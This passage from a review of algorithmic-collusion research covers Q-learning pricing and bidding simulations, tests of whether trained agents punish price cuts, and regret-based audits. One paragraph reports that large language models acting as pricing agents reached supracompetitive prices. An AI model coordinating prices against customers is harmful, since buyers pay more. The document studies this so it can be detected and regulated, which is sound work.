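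The prices also depend on which rival a program trained with. In an experiment with 15 prices, asynchronous learners averaged 9.08 in training. When Asker and colleagues then paired programs from different training runs and stopped them from learning, the average price fell to about 4.7, still above the highest Nash price of 2.57. For synchronous learners, the average fell less, from 3.91 to 3.1. When the re-paired asynchronous programs continued to learn, the average over the first 10,000 periods was 6.29 if demand was the same as in training and 4.76 if it was not. A firm that trains its software in a simulator and then faces an unfamiliar rival may therefore see much lower prices than in the simulation.

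Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study patient learners that reach high profits without the kind of error that coupling involves. Each player holds beliefs about its rivals' rules of behaviour, plays a nearly optimal reply given those beliefs and regularly tests them against what it observes. It replaces beliefs that fail and occasionally replaces beliefs that pass, but the latter happens less often the higher its expected profit.

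The player with the least to lose is therefore the most likely to disturb the current situation. In the long run, play stays near equilibria in which the worst-off player earns as much as possible. Wang and Wu apply this to firms that repeatedly choose quantities. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe one another accurately enough, every lasting outcome gives each of them more than the one-period Nash profit. Identical firms can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly profit.

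These outcomes are approximate equilibria of the repeated game, so no firm could gain much by changing its behaviour alone. A coupled Q-learner, by contrast, could earn more by undercutting in any period when both firms charge the high price. More exploration disrupts the high price in the coupling model, whereas in Wang and Wu's model it leads the firms towards higher profits. A rule requiring more exploration could therefore help against coupled learners but not against the learners in Wang and Wu's model.

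### What a firm has to know

Firms may lack the information they would need to use synchronous updating as a remedy. To calculate what every price would have earned, a program needs its rival's price, its own costs and the demand for its product at any pair of prices. An asynchronous learner needs only its own price and profit.

Asker and colleagues reply that firms rarely know as little as an asynchronous learner does. A shopkeeper who sees how much she sells at one price can guess something about how much she would sell at others. They expect real software to fall between the two extremes. Their rule based on one such guess, that demand slopes downward, lowered the median price from 8.34 to 2.13 and sped up learning at least tenfold.

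The rule was somewhat less effective with logit demand, where the median fell from 8.59 to 2.89, against a Nash price of 2.53, and one run still reached 9.60. In the running example, it would not correct either estimate. When both firms charge 0.8, each sells 0.24 units. Downward-sloping demand implies that a firm would have sold at least as many at 0.4, for a profit of at least 0.096. The true profit is 0.24, but a lower bound of 0.096 does not change an estimate of 0.178. When both charge 0.4 and each sells 0.36 units, the rule implies that 0.8 would have earned at most 0.288, which does not change an estimate of 0.192. The rule is most informative when a firm that is undercut loses every customer, because the program can then infer that every higher price would also have earned nothing. Its success may also depend on the very high starting estimates in these experiments, which leave large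 errors to correct.

Asker and colleagues mention other partial solutions, including imperfect demand models, and the type of imperfection matters. The bounds from downward-sloping demand are true whatever the rival charged in that period, so a program that uses them may learn little but does not learn anything false. But a demand curve fitted without the rival's price can suffer from omitted-variable bias and so bring back the high prices that synchronous updating is supposed to prevent.

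A firm that has the information needed for synchronous updating may still have no reason to use it. When Asker and colleagues paired a synchronous learner with an asynchronous one in the market for identical products, both ended at a price of 2.13. A firm that switched to synchronous updating on its own would therefore see its profit fall from about 3.2 per period to about 0.06. With logit demand, mixed pairs reached median prices of 3.69 and 4.10, far below the 8.59 of two asynchronous learners. In both markets, a firm earns at least as much with the asynchronous program as with the synchronous one, whichever its rival uses. Competing firms could therefore each choose the asynchronous program without any agreement, as long as they compare the programs by profits after prices have settled.

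## Simulated first-price auctions in which bidders learn to bid low

Competing sellers may have neither the information nor the incentive to update synchronously, but in an auction the organiser sets the rule for what the winner pays and decides what bidders are told afterwards. In simulations, both choices can change whether bidding programs settle on competitive bids or very low ones.

The highest bidder wins in both first-price and second-price auctions, but pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. A buyer that values an item at 1 and pays 0.3 makes a profit of 0.7, so buyers who all bid low gain at the seller's expense, just as sellers who all charge high prices gain at their customers' expense. Each buyer is tempted to bid slightly more than its rivals and win every auction, much as a seller is tempted to undercut its competitors.

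### Two bidders and 19 possible bids

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two Q-learners without memory that bid against each other repeatedly. Each values the item at 1 and can bid any multiple of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95. Ties are broken at random. Each bidder observes only its own result and updates asynchronously. If both bid b, each earns (1 − b)/2 per auction on average, which is 0.475 at the lowest bid and 0.025 at the highest.

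The competitive bid is close to 1 in both formats. In the second-price auction, a bidder's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so bidding 0.95 is never worse than bidding less. In the first-price auction, if both bidders bid the same amount below 0.90, either can gain by bidding one step higher. Banchio and Skrzypacz give 0.95 as the only Nash bid in both formats. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, find that 0.90 is also a Nash bid in the first-price auction, since two bidders at 0.90 earn 0.05 each and neither would earn more by moving to 0.95 alone.

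Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each. In the second-price format, the bidders always ended up bidding 0.95. In the first-price format, the final bid averaged 0.24 and varied widely between runs. The collusion index would be 0.79 if applied to these first-price bids.

Learned punishment would not explain this gap, even if the bidders had enough memory to punish each other. A threat to bid 0.95 forever would keep both bidders at 0.05 if their discount factor were at least 0.49 in the first-price format or 0.51 in the second-price format. If the bidders instead took turns winning, low bids would be easier to sustain in the second-price format. Repeated-game theory therefore predicts either almost no difference between the formats or a difference in the opposite direction.

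The bidders might also have stopped exploring too soon. Their exploration rate began at 2.5% and fell so quickly that each made only about 125 random bids per run. Most of their early search happened because their starting estimates were set above anything they could earn. To check this, Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 100 million auctions with a constant exploration rate of 0.1%. First-price bids still stayed low most of the time, although they kept moving between several low levels.

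### Why the payment rule matters

Banchio and Skrzypacz considered four explanations for the gap and designed an experiment for each.

The researchers tested whether second-price auctions are more competitive simply because they are easier to learn, since one bid is best whatever the rival does. They had the winner pay a weighted average of the two bids. Bidders still reached the competitive level when the winner's own bid had a small weight, and low bids became gradually more common as that weight grew. This is evidence against the explanation. Once the winner's own bid has any weight, no single bid is best against every rival bid, so even a small weight should have disrupted competition.

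The results hardly changed when the researchers limited bidders' experiments to one step above or below the current bid. They did this to test whether first-price bidders bid low because they rarely discover that a higher bid earns more. If two bidders both bid 0.35, each earns 0.325 on average. In a second-price auction, either could double that with any higher bid. In a first-price auction, only bids from 0.40 to 0.65 earn more, and a bid of 0.80 earns just 0.20. Limiting experiments to one step removes most of this difference between the formats.

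It is also possible that second-price bidders would keep bidding low if they ever reached low bids, but that their early search makes them unlikely to get that low. Banchio and Skrzypacz started both bidders at 0.40 and had them explore more. Second-price bids still climbed to the competitive level, while first-price bids stayed low.

The remaining explanation is that a first-price winner earns more by outbidding its rival as narrowly as it can. If the rival bids 0.20, the winner earns 0.75 by bidding 0.25 but only 0.40 by bidding 0.60. A second-price winner pays 0.20 in both cases, so it has no reason to lower its bid. To imitate the first-price incentive, the researchers made bidders sometimes choose the lowest bid whose estimate was close to the highest. Bids then tended to end below the competitive level in both formats, although some difference between them remained.

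This result shows that a downward pull can produce low bids in a second-price auction, but not that it causes them in a first-price auction. Banchio and Skrzypacz call the result "highly suggestive". The experiment with weighted payments supports their view, because the gain from lowering a winning bid grows with the weight on that bid, and low bids also became more common as the weight increased.

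### From 0.3 to 0.4 and back

Suppose both bidders in a first-price auction bid 0.3 until one of them tries 0.4. The average profits per auction are:

| Bids (first, second bidder) | First bidder's profit | Second bidder's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.4, 0.3 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The first bidder soon ranks 0.4 highest. The second loses every auction, so its estimate for 0.3 falls and it tries other bids, but it keeps losing until it bids at least 0.4. If it settles on 0.4, each bidder earns 0.30 on average, and both estimates for 0.4 start to fall. Neither bidder revises its estimate for 0.3, which still reflects the time when both earned 0.35 with that bid. Eventually 0.3 looks better again and both try to return to it. The same kind of coupling can keep two asynchronous Q-learners at high prices.

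A bidder that returns to 0.3 alone loses every auction, so the two need some luck to return together. The first-price rule makes this easier. If the second bidder returns to 0.3 while the first stays at 0.4, the first earns 0.60 but could earn 0.65 by bidding 0.35. If it learns this, the second has to bid only 0.35 to win half the auctions again. In a second-price auction, the first bidder would earn 0.70 whether it bid 0.4 or 0.95, so it would gain nothing by lowering its bid. If its bid drifts upwards, the second bidder has to match a higher bid.

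The same account helps explain why bids average 0.24 rather than 0.05, the level that would earn the two bidders the most together. While the bidders are still searching, a bid of 0.5 wins about half the time but a bid of 0.05 almost never does, so they rarely learn what 0.05 could earn them. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this by adding bids from −0.3 to 0, which amount to sitting out. Against a rival that picks at random, 0.05 then wins almost 30% of the time, and the bidders settled on the lowest positive bids more often.

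### Reserve prices and more bidders

A seller can refuse bids below a reserve price. With a reserve of 0.2, second-price bids stayed at the competitive level and first-price bids looked similar to before, except that none were below 0.2. The reserve therefore raises the lowest bids without making the bidders compete. Bids below the reserve work like the negative bids in the previous experiment and help the bidders settle on the lowest bid the seller accepts.

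Adding a third Q-learning bidder to the first-price auction made low bids harder to sustain at the original discount factor of 0.99, but they returned at a discount factor of 0.999.

In another experiment, the two Q-learners faced an additional bidder whose bids were random between 0 and 1. The best common bid for the two learners was then 0.5, but they mostly bid 0.6 or 0.65. Two learners that both bid b earn b(1 − b)/2 each, which is 0.125 at 0.5, 0.120 at 0.6 and 0.114 at 0.65, compared with 0.024 at 0.95. The random bidder therefore raises what the seller receives, but these profits suggest that it leaves the learners most of their gain from bidding low. Banchio and Skrzypacz conclude instead that it cuts this gain significantly.

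### Telling bidders what would have won

Google switched its Ad Manager display auctions from second-price to first-price in 2019. At the same time, it began telling buyers the minimum bid that would have won each auction, which is all the information a bidder needs for synchronous updating.

When Banchio and Skrzypacz gave their first-price bidders this information, bids rose almost to the competitive level in 500 simulations. In the example, a bidder that has moved to 0.4 also calculates that 0.3 would have lost against its rival's 0.4, so its estimate for 0.3 falls and it has no reason to go back. Bids rose one step at a time. Occasionally both bidders experimented at once and their bids fell to a lower level, but the bids soon rose again. Many runs ended at 0.90, the second of the two Nash bids.

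Banchio and Skrzypacz regard Google's decision as support for their finding. The support is weak, because Google may have had other reasons to publish the number and the decision does not show how bids responded. Banchio and Skrzypacz also warn that the information could backfire, because bidders with a memory could use it to take turns winning and to notice when a rival bids out of turn.

In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, Rawat (2026) found that synchronous updating had the opposite effect. The study varied ten features of an auction with Q-learning bidders, including the format, the number of bidders, the discount factor and the updating rule, and simulated 100,000 auctions in each of 1,024 runs. All bidders valued the item at 1. On average, sellers earned about 0.07 more per auction when bidders updated asynchronously than when they updated synchronously. The estimated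 effects imply that asynchronous updating raised revenue by less in first-price auctions, about 0.035.

In these runs, the format made almost no difference to average revenue, which was 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price auctions. First-price revenue was this high partly because half the runs had four bidders and half had a reserve price of 0.5. But the gap is also small for bidders like those of Banchio and Skrzypacz. For two asynchronous bidders with a high discount factor, Rawat's estimates imply that the first-price format earns about 0.02 less, not 0.71 less.

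Rawat does not investigate the causes, but the amount of exploration is a plausible one. Rawat's ε-greedy bidders began by choosing every bid at random and reduced the share of random bids over 90,000 auctions. On the linear schedule, each made about 45,000 random bids, compared with about 125 in the original study. Old estimates can stay in place when bidders rarely explore, and Rawat's bidders spent much less time exploring rarely.

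### Other learners in the same auction

Bichler and colleagues used the same values and the same 19 bids but changed the bidding programs. They simulated 500,000 auctions per run and repeated each experiment 100 times.

| Programs in the first-price auction | Where bids ended |
|---|---|
| Two Q-learners with the original settings | Low |
| Two Q-learners with constant exploration | Cycles that often returned to low bids |
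| Two Q-learners with a discount factor of 0.25 | Closer to the competitive level |
| Two Q-learners with starting estimates of zero and constant exploration | Competitive |
| Two UCB programs | Low |
| Two programs using Exp3, Thompson sampling or ε-greedy | Competitive |
| One Q-learner and one Exp3 program | Competitive, after a longer time |

The original result was therefore reproducible, but changing only the starting estimates removed it from the version with constant exploration. Bichler and colleagues suggest that high starting estimates give Q-learners a hidden bias toward low bids. Coupling theory also allows either outcome, depending on the starting estimates. In Rawat's runs, by contrast, the starting estimates hardly affected revenue, perhaps because the many random bids corrected them.

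The discount factor may matter because ties are broken at random. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99, losing an auction lowers a bidder's estimate for its highest-ranked bid by only 0.05%, since most of that estimate consists of expected future profits. With a discount factor of 0.25, each loss lowers it by 3.75%. If two bidders share a low bid and one loses five ties in a row, its estimate for that bid falls by about 17% instead of 0.25%, which can make it switch to another bid.

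Bichler and colleagues conclude that low bidding is the exception. They also say that mixed pairs of algorithms always converged to the Nash equilibrium, but in their own results some Q-learners paired with UCB or ε-greedy still bid below the Nash level. By contrast, pairing UCB with Exp3 led to much higher bids than pairing UCB with itself, as one would expect if low bids require both programs to move together.

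According to Bichler and colleagues, a 2022 paper by Deng and others proves that bidders using mean-based algorithms converge to the Nash equilibrium in repeated first-price auctions with fixed values, as long as at least two bidders share the highest value. It is an open question whether they also converge when one bidder values the item more than all the others. The proof covers Exp3 but not asynchronous Q-learners.

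### When the second-price format earns less

In the simulations so far, each bidder valued every item at 1. Rawat also simulated bidders whose values change from auction to auction. Some used Q-learning and others used contextual bandits, which estimate the profit from each bid separately for different circumstances, such as different signals of the item's value. The contextual bandits were LinUCB, which is a version of UCB, and a version of Thompson sampling.

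Two other programs used budget pacing, which means they scaled their bids up or down to spend a budget evenly over a fixed period. One rescales its bids after each auction according to what it has just paid, and the other adjusts them according to the gap between planned and actual spending so far. In the table, revenue is per auction for the learning programs and per 1,000 auctions for the pacing programs.

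| Bidding program | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue | First-price compared with second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed values | 0.819 | 0.813 | +0.8% |
| Q-learning, changing values | 0.432 | 0.486 | −11.0% |
| LinUCB | 0.411 | 0.507 | −19.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.486 | 0.532 | −8.7% |
| Pacing by latest payment | 4,441 | 4,073 | +9.0% |
| Pacing by spending gap | 4,109 | 3,193 | +28.7% |

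The advantage of second-price auctions therefore depends on the algorithm. It is much smaller for these learners than in the original study, absent for Q-learners with fixed values, and reversed for pacing bidders. In the experiments with changing values, theory predicts that competitive bidders would generate equal revenue in both formats, so the gaps in those rows suggest that the bidders do not fully learn to bid competitively. But the simulations record only revenue and bids, and Rawat makes no claim about the mechanism behind the gaps.

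The reversal is easier to explain. With tight budgets, pacing bidders spend similar amounts in either format. Loose budgets no longer determine revenue, and the winner pays its full bid in a first-price auction but less in a second-price auction. Rawat's estimates for pacing by spending gap fit this pattern, implying that the first-price format earns about 130 more per 1,000 auctions with tight budgets and about 1,700 more with loose ones.

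The number of bidders usually affected revenue more than the auction format did. Going from two to four bidders raised revenue by 21% when the bidders were Q-learners with fixed values and by 57% when they used LinUCB. For pacing bidders, budget size had the largest effect.

It is unclear which row of the table best describes online advertising. Rawat says that pacing dominates on the major platforms, while Bichler and colleagues consider bandit algorithms a natural choice for bidding within milliseconds. Advertising firms keep their programs confidential.

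### Low bids without a failure to compete

First-price auctions can raise less revenue even if every bidder has learned to compete. Advertisers often give an agency a fixed budget and judge it by return on investment, the profit from an advertisement divided by its price. Bichler and colleagues calculated competitive bids for bidders who seek a high return on investment.

Suppose two bidders' values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the seller accepts bids from 0.05. In a first-price auction, a profit-maximising bidder with a value of 1 bids about 0.50 in equilibrium. One that maximises return on investment bids only 0.25, because its return rises steeply as the price falls. In a second-price auction, both would bid their full value. The seller therefore earns less from the first-price format, although neither bidder could do better by changing its bid. In simulations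 with three such bidders, Exp3 learned these equilibrium bids.

Some advertising exchanges reported large revenue losses after they switched to first-price auctions. These losses alone do not show that bidding programs failed to compete, because bidders with certain goals would pay less in the new format even if they competed.

### Language models as bidders

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer replace the Q-learners with large language models. An appendix describes first-price auctions between two of these models, where both value the item at the same amount, either 1, 3.2 or 10. After each auction, both bidders find out whether they won and the minimum bid that would have won.

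This feedback made Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders competitive, so low bids in this setting would need an explanation other than missing information about the rival's bid. In this setting, unlike in theirs, both bidders, which are language models, bid their full value and earn nothing at the Nash equilibrium, so neither would lose profit by bidding less. Banchio and Skrzypacz capped bids at 0.95 to avoid this, since a bidder that is indifferent between bids may bid low for no strategic reason.

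A Q-learner's updating rule determines how the minimum winning bid changes its estimates. A language model has no such rule, so the effect of this feedback may depend on the model's instructions. Fish and colleagues' main experiments were on pricing, and the language models in them reached supracompetitive prices. Rawat notes that seemingly harmless changes to the models' instructions changed the outcome substantially.

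## Tests of whether trained agents punish, and what a deviating firm would gain

Most of the learners in these simulations had no memory of past prices, so they could not have learned to punish a rival. A program that remembers last period's prices can learn to punish, but researchers cannot tell from high prices alone whether it has. To find out, they stop the learning, change one price by hand and record how the trained programs react.

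### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind. Two Q-learners sold similar products with a unit cost of 1 and logit demand, which gives a Nash price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.93. Each chose from 15 prices based on both firms' previous prices, with a discount factor of 0.95. They tried random prices less and less often, until neither program's rule had changed for 100,000 periods. The average profit gain was 85%.

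The researchers then ran what economists call an impulse-response test. They forced one program to cut its price for a single period, to the level that earned the most against its rival's current price. After that, both programs followed their learned rules. If both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next period, almost regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and on average it reduced the firm's discounted profits by 3 to 4%.

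Calvano and colleagues interpret the rival's reaction as punishment. After one program was forced to cut its price slightly, both programs went even lower before returning to their earlier prices, which would be odd if prices were just drifting back. In about half of the runs, each program's rule was a best reply to its rival's along the usual path of prices. The average loss from not using a best reply was only 0.2%.

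In simpler markets, researchers can read the learned rule directly. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) finds that the most successful Q-learners in such a market use "win-stay lose-shift". With two prices, a firm using this rule charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last period and the low price otherwise, so a single cut leads to one period of low prices for both. The algorithm in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) also punishes for one period, which is enough to make undercutting unprofitable in that experiment. But in the running example, where the Nash price is 0.4 and the monopoly price is 0.8, deterrence takes at least two periods of punishment.

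### Genuine and spurious collusion

In *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (2023), the same four economists call collusion genuine if a reward-punishment strategy sustains the high prices, and spurious if the programs merely miss a chance to earn more. By this standard, two UCB programs at the high price collude spuriously, as do Q-learners with coupled estimates. *Learning to Charge More* also classifies as spurious one of its own results, in which Q-learners lock in a high price.

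By the economists' two criteria, genuine collusion should disappear when the programs have no memory or do not value the future, and the programs should punish a forced price cut. To try out these criteria, they simulated two firms that sold identical products with a cost of 1 to customers who would pay up to 2.

| Programs | Random exploration, neutral starting estimates | Very high starting estimates, no random exploration |
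|---|---|---|
| No memory | About 1.07, the lowest price above cost | Well above cost |
| Memory, little weight on the future | Competitive | High |
| Memory, much weight on the future | High, with over 80% of monopoly profits | High |

They conclude that high starting estimates cause spurious collusion and that patient programs with memory and random exploration can collude genuinely. The first conclusion does not cover all the learners described so far, because firms that fit a demand curve without their rivals' prices have no such starting estimates and can still reach the monopoly price. The second conclusion depends on the impulse-response test, because the comparison across columns and rows shows only that patience and memory raise prices. Patience and memory could raise prices without a threat of punishment, for example by changing what the programs learn about situations they rarely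 encounter.

### Reactions to price rises and to new rivals

Epivent and Lambin's *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (2024) found that a forced price rise also triggers a price war. Some of their programs settled on outcomes worse than Nash and penalised any departure from them. A firm that wants to protect a high price has little reason to punish a rival for charging more. Calvano and colleagues reply that this is still genuine collusion, because a grim trigger can also respond to price rises, but they call the behaviour puzzling.

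Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe a more basic objection from Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, who showed that the same pattern can come from rules that are neither a reward-punishment strategy nor an equilibrium. After a forced price cut, the rival can cut its price, both prices can recover and the forced cut can lose money, even though a different deviation would have been profitable. A complete test therefore has to consider every possible deviation. Den Boer and co-authors did this when firms had two prices to choose from, but could not list all the possibilities for 15.

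Other researchers paired trained programs with new rivals. A general rule for punishing undercutting should still work against an unfamiliar opponent. When Calvano and colleagues re-matched their programs and let them keep learning, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

If programs keep learning after they are re-matched, it is hard to tell which behaviour they learned earlier. Eschenbaum and co-authors (whose work Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also summarise) therefore switched learning off, and the re-matched programs returned to Nash pricing on average. But prices stayed high after re-matching when each program remembered only its own last price. Such a program cannot punish a price cut because it has no record of its rival's price.

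### 1,024 pairs with learning switched off

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso applied these tests together to 1,024 pairs of Q-learners. They trained each pair for two million periods in the market model used by Calvano and colleagues, then stopped learning and exploration. The average collusion index was 0.668.

Their programs passed the original test. After a forced one-period cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and both prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006. On average, the cut gained 0.035 in the first period and lost 0.208 in discounted profits afterwards. It was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92%.

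Several further tests suggest that the programs did not learn a general rule for punishing price cuts:

- **Price rises.** When the researchers forced one program up to the monopoly price, its rival cut its own price in 960 pairs, to about 1.51 on average.
- **A rival that punishes.** The researchers paired each program with a grim trigger that began at a high price. Of the 2,048 programs, 1,577 (77%) undercut it within four periods and never returned to the high price.
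- **New partners.** In 2,000 random re-matchings, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and 7.4% of the new pairs priced below Nash.

Re-matched programs did no better when their original pairs had settled on the same price, with an index of 0.138. Without this comparison, re-matching would be weak evidence if the programs enforced different prices, since each would treat its new partner's usual price as a violation.

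The researchers put most weight on another result: in 914 pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from all 225 possible combinations of last period's prices. A return after a price cut is therefore weak evidence that the programs were punishing the cut, since prices would have returned from any combination. Even pairs of randomly filled Q-tables returned in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs. Calvano and colleagues had noticed the same property in 92% of their runs, but interpreted it as programs restarting cooperation after a punishment.

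Firms that return to the high price from every starting point may still punish undercutting. Two firms that use win-stay lose-shift with two prices do both. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso built punishing rules by hand within the same table of states and prices, which shows that the programs could represent such rules but not that they would have learned them.

The rival's price drop may also require less learning than it seems to. Calvano and colleagues set the starting estimates to what each price would earn against a rival that picks at random. Under their demand formula, a price of about 1.58 has the highest starting estimate in every state, well below the 1.78 that many trained pairs charge. A program that has learned little about an unfamiliar state would therefore tend to cut its price there, whether the other program had just charged less or more. On average, the rival drops its price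 to about 1.54, slightly below 1.58, so the starting estimates explain at most part of the drop.

### The deviation that pays

How much a firm could gain from the best possible deviation bears most directly on deterrence. With the rival's rule fixed, the problem has 225 states and 15 prices, and a computer can solve it exactly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso solved it for all 2,048 programs. Switching to the best reply raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average and by 93.7% at most. Only 124 programs were already using a best reply, and both programs were doing so in only one pair.

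A one-period cut can lose money in 92% of pairs, even though a better plan gains this much, because the deviating program then goes back to its own learned rule, which may respond badly to what follows. Suppose a firm in the running example has learned to always charge 0.8, and its rival responds to any lower price by charging 0.4 for one period and then returning to 0.8 whatever happens. Forcing the firm down to 0.53 for one period raises its profit from 0.192 to 0.256. In the next period it is back at 0.8 while its rival charges 0.4, so it earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95, the cut costs it 0.118 overall.

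A firm that planned ahead would charge 0.4 during the rival's low-price period, earn 0.144 instead of nothing, and gain 0.018 overall. Repeating the two steps indefinitely would raise its discounted profit by 4.9%. The impulse-response test would show a price war, a full recovery and an unprofitable cut, even though the rival's reaction deters only a firm that responds to it badly.

*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* shows that a learning algorithm can find such plans without an exact calculation. The paper keeps the trained rivals fixed and retrains one program, which learns to exploit its rival's collusive rule with a strategy more complex than a single undercut. The paper proposes this as a way to detect collusion, since the program could not gain this way if its rival were pricing competitively.

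Lopes de Moraes and De Losso concede that the rival's reaction deters a simple one-period price cut, so they call the deterrence incomplete. They also accept that trained programs can rebuild high prices with a new partner if they keep learning. They do not dispute the finding of Calvano and colleagues that about half of the runs reached an equilibrium on the usual path. But they read the calculation behind it as covering only one price change at a time, followed by the program's own rule, so it could have missed longer deviations. However, Calvano and colleagues describe the calculation as a comparison with the best reply to the rival's rule, which would include longer deviations, so the two results remain hard to reconcile.

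Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained their agents differently, for a fixed number of periods and with the market restarted every 10,000. When they trained five pairs by the original method, a one-period cut was unprofitable in all five and the best deviation gained 10.4%. More complete training may reduce the gain, but five pairs are too few to say by how much. Their collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 available prices to 0.24 with 100, but Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices when each run continued until it settled.

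All of this evidence comes from Q-learners that store a separate estimate for each state and price, mostly in one simulated market. Programs that use neural networks can generalise across states and might learn to punish more consistently. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* says there is no evidence that Q-learning is particularly widespread in pricing.

### Would firms drop an algorithm that forgoes profit?

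Calvano and colleagues expected firms to abandon programs that grossly fail to optimise. A gain of 17.5% would be a strong reason to do so, but a firm can calculate that gain only if it has a copy of its rival's program. Otherwise it has to experiment with its real prices, and a rival that is still learning may change its pricing rule in the meantime.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* disproves another assumption behind the objection, that high prices without threats require at least one firm to optimise badly. In its simplest market, two firms with no costs sell identical products, and customers buy from the cheaper firm at any price up to 1. The monopoly price is 1 and the competitive price is close to zero. One firm, the leader, commits to a no-regret algorithm, and the other, the follower, looks for a profitable way to price against it. The follower can do well even if it considers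 only strategies that draw prices from a fixed probability distribution. These strategies ignore the leader's prices, so they cannot contain a threat.

Suppose the follower picks any price between 0 and 1 with equal probability. If the leader charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. The leader therefore learns to charge 0.5 and earns 0.25 on average. The follower makes the sale whenever it draws a price below 0.5, and earns 0.125 on average. Customers pay an average of 0.375, far above the competitive price, although the follower hardly optimises.

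Both firms' profits rise if the follower uses a better lottery, charging at least p with probability 1/(e × p) for every p between 1/e and 1, where e is about 2.718. The leader then earns about 1/e, or 0.37, at any price in this range. If the follower makes high prices very slightly more likely, the leader learns to charge close to 1. The follower is cheaper about 63% of the time and also earns about 0.37. Customers pay 2/e on average, or about 0.74, a level the paper's numerical calculations also support.

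Once the leader charges almost 1, the follower could earn nearly 1 in the next period by charging slightly less. If it kept doing so, the leader's algorithm would learn to undercut it. The follower therefore has a reason to keep to its lottery, although neither firm has programmed a threat. The paper proves that a suitable leader and lottery form a Nash equilibrium in the choice of algorithms, so neither firm would gain by switching algorithms.

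This answers the general objection, but it does not show that correlated learners' high prices would last. The leader in this model can work out what every price would have earned, and the follower draws its prices independently. By contrast, coupled Q-learners and UCB programs that move in step miss profitable price cuts.

### Audits that look for forgone profit

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that looks for missed profits rather than threats. For each price a firm charged, the auditor takes the periods in which it charged that price and calculates how much more the firm could have earned by charging the best single alternative, with rivals' prices unchanged. The average of these gains over all periods is the firm's calibrated regret, also known as swap regret. If it shrinks towards zero over time, the firm passes, whatever its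 rivals do.

A simpler test would compare the firm's profit with what the best single price would have earned, but a firm with private information can evade it. In one of the paper's examples, a seller recognises buyers who would pay at most 0.5 for either firm's product. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, matching its rival's collusive price. No single price would have earned more, so the seller passes the simpler test. The audit examines the sales at 0.66 separately and finds that 0.60 would have earned more.

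The table applies the same idea to learners from the earlier examples. The gain is how much more a firm would earn if it alone changed its price or bid.

| Learners | Price or bid of both | Best alternative | Gain in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that fit a demand curve, price correlation 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 2% |
| The same firms, price correlation 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 12.5% |
| UCB firms with little noise | 0.75 | 0.52 | 26% |
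| Asynchronous Q-learners with identical products | 8.34 | 8.24 | 97% |
| Q-learning bidders in a first-price auction | 0.30 | 0.35 | 86% |

The audit could flag most of these learners, but the firms in the first row would be hard to catch. They charge 20% more than the Nash price of 0.67, yet each forgoes only 2% of its profit, because profit changes little near its peak. Any real audit has to tolerate some regret, since every firm needs time to learn. An audit that tolerated regret of a few per cent of profit would pass these firms, even though their customers pay substantially more than the Nash price.

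The audit treats firms the same whether or not they punish. Two firms that both charge 0.8 in the running example would fail whether they used a grim trigger or UCB, because the calculation holds the rival's prices fixed and ignores any price war a deviation might start. In the leader-follower market, the leader could pass, but the follower would fail. When the follower charged 0.5, for instance, it could have earned almost twice as much by charging slightly less than the leader. Hartline, Long and Zhang accept that some firms that fail may not have colluded, but they argue that the standard is fair because algorithms that meet it already exist.

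An auditor usually doesn't know a firm's costs, so the proposal uses the cost within a plausible range that makes the firm's regret smallest. This can greatly understate regret. In the running example, a firm with no costs that charges 0.8 against a rival at 0.8 forgoes 0.064 per period. If the auditor considers costs of up to 0.3 plausible, measured regret falls to about 0.012. If the auditor accepts a cost of 0.53, measured regret disappears, because 0.8 would then be the best reply. The authors acknowledge that firms could act as if their costs were higher than they are, and note that regulators face the same problem with human price setters.

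The auditor must also estimate what the firm would have earned at prices it did not charge. The proposed method relies on the firm choosing prices at random with known probabilities, and it weights each result according to the probability of the price, much as Exp3 does. A UCB program that never randomises would first have to start randomising, which might itself lower its price. The method also requires each firm's random choices to be independent of its rivals'. Suppose two firms use the same random numbers and always draw the same price, 0.4 or 0.8 with equal probability. The weighted data then show profits of 0.144 at the low price and 0.192 at the high price, so the auditor would see no reason for the firm to switch away from the high price, because of the same omitted-variable bias that misleads the firms.

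A stricter rule would ban every correlation between competing algorithms, but Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, show that such a ban can conflict with good learning. They prove that in some games, learners with no calibrated regret inevitably generate correlations that contain useful information about their rivals' behaviour. A ban on all such information could therefore prohibit algorithms that pass the audit. The theorem relies on specially constructed games, so it does not imply that these correlations are necessary in every market.

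## Evidence from real markets

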